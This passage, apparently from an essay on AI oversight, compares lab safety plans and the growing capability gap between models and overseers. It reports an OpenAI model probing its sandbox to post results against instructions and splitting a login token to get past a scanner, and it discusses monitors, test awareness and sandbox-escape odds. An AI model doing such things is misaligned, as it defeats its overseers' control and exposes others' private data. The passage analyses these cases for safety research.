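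That evidence is now dated, since two of the frontier models that Elasky and colleagues used as debaters solved most of their puzzles from the benchmark's second version. This weakens one reason for putting off the problem of goal drift, though it does not show that goal drift has become a serious risk.

### Anthropic's policy and its automated researchers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The 2025 version called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, uses safety roadmaps and risk reports.

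An affirmative case limits risk without limiting the capability gap between a model and its overseers. Anthropic could make one for a model barely more capable than its overseers, or for a much more capable model with no access to anything it could damage. Limiting risk makes sense for a company deciding whether to use a model, since a wide gap is dangerous only if the model can do harm. But an acceptable level of risk today does not show whether the same overseers could supervise a more capable successor.

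Anthropic has also tried a small version of OpenAI's 2023 idea with the agents that searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. The oversight consisted of an answer key and people who disqualified entries that gamed the score. An answer key stays as accurate when the agents become more capable, though they may get better at gaming the score. Research on aligning a more capable successor usually has no answer key, so people would have to judge the methods.

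### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was too persistent for its safeguards. The model can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's usual tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (a restricted computing environment), found one and submitted its work. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

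In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's safeguards had mostly checked individual actions, and each action in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole is not. The important gap was between how far the model's plans extended and how much of them the overseer examined at once. Neither test accuracy nor model size measures this gap.

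OpenAI paused access and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then decides whether the model may continue.

To test the changes, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. The comparison is imprecise because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The test is reasonable evidence that the monitor can handle failures OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar failures or a more capable model.

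OpenAI then restored limited access. It had learned from incidents, not from advance measurement, that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need limited deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause. This approach works well if the first failures are small. But OpenAI could not take back the method after others had seen it on GitHub, and a more serious first failure might be equally hard to reverse.

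### Safety cases and reviews

In August 2026, OpenAI stated that its monitoring, alignment and security standards must stay ahead of the risks from more capable models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If new problems emerge at each level, a developer cannot simply extend the previous model's safety case to the next one.

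According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. They recommend a live monitor that misses few misaligned actions, with an alert system that can pause a run and contact staff. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that would block further progress. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, which makes the overseer look more effective than it is.

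The guidelines also suggest using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox. OpenAI's November plan, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes teams of the company's strongest models doing this continuously. The attackers are then about as capable as the models the sandbox has to contain, which makes the test realistic. But a sandbox that withstands today's strongest models may still have weaknesses that a more capable or persistent model would find.

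The November plan requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, OpenAI decides whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. This test is more useful than a capability limit alone because it compares the model with the measures meant to control it. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, with no live internet access, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

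OpenAI also evaluates monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. If developers tracked monitorability from one model to the next, they might notice oversight weakening before an incident occurred.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations already show such a decline. The company relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but can depend on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. Written reasoning gives an overseer information it might not have worked out alone, so losing it would widen the information gap even if neither the overseer's nor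 the model's ability changed.

He also points out that, under any plan with a stated range, a developer may not know whether a model has passed the ceiling. As models surpass people in more areas, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

The main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | How capable the model may be | Overseer | Limit on the gap | Reason to stop or reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
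| OpenAI's Superalignment, 2023 | About as capable as the best alignment researchers at first | People with AI assistants | A ceiling on the first system | Dangerous skills develop too far |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 99th percentile of skilled adults or above, with superintelligence deferred | People helped by the AI system, plus cheaper monitors | "Moderately stronger" than the overseer | A red team disproves an assumption |
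| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 version | Depends on the remaining risk | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases | Acceptable risk instead of a distance | Anthropic cannot make the affirmative case |
| OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | No stated ceiling | A monitor of the whole sequence, then the user | None stated | An incident or an alert |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Depends on the protections at each stage | Monitors and safety reviewers | Protections must suffice for the model's capabilities and access | The model does not pass a safety review |

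### Is it enough to plan for the next few steps?

Limiting a model's capability does not show that the overseer can supervise it. Shah and colleagues offer a reason why a plan may not need to set a maximum gap between model and overseer. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Developers can then test their methods at each level, correct them and prepare for "the next several scales". They would meet a narrow gap before a wide one, and could put off planning for the wide one.

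This is a good reason not to design for every future system now. But continuity limits only how much each model improves on the last, so the gap between new models and an overseer who stays the same can keep growing. If one model matches a human overseer and each new generation is 100 Elo points better than the last, the fourth new generation is 400 points ahead of that person. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would usually fail at that gap in three of their four games.

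The overseer therefore has to improve too. Shah and colleagues propose bootstrapping, in which already aligned models help to align the next ones. They point out that each step requires a genuinely aligned model. Containment may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it does not make the model do its best to align a successor. Sabotage is also hard to detect in original research, so a clean safety record under containment is not enough evidence to make a model the next overseer.

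Gradual progress can also cause a sudden loss of control. Suppose two equally skilled models each have a 1% chance of escaping a sandbox per attempt. If one gives up after 10 attempts, it escapes about 10% of the time, while one that makes 500 attempts escapes about 99% of the time. OpenAI's GitHub incident resembles this, since the company says earlier models failed partly because they were less persistent.

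The steps must also leave enough time for testing. The continuity assumption is about inputs, not the calendar, and Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research will greatly speed up progress. In a simple economic model they use, AI does all the research with a fixed amount of hardware. The efficiency of AI software, A, then grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^γ,

where k is a constant. If γ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With γ = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. A safety test that takes five months fits into the first three doublings but not the fourth, even though capability never jumps.

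The evidence they cite on γ is mixed. The estimate for computer chess is slightly below 1, while the typical estimate in several other fields is above 1 but too uncertain to be conclusive. The model also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look faster than it would be.

Shah and colleagues would use AI to speed up safety research as well, and expect it to help safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future. This could keep testing on schedule, but AI systems would do more of it, so developers would need to know how far to trust those systems to judge more capable ones.

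Continuity is useful only if developers are prepared to stop between steps. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could make such decisions easier to check by committing in advance to a threshold, such as its monitor catching 95% of the misbehaviour that testers elicit from each new model.
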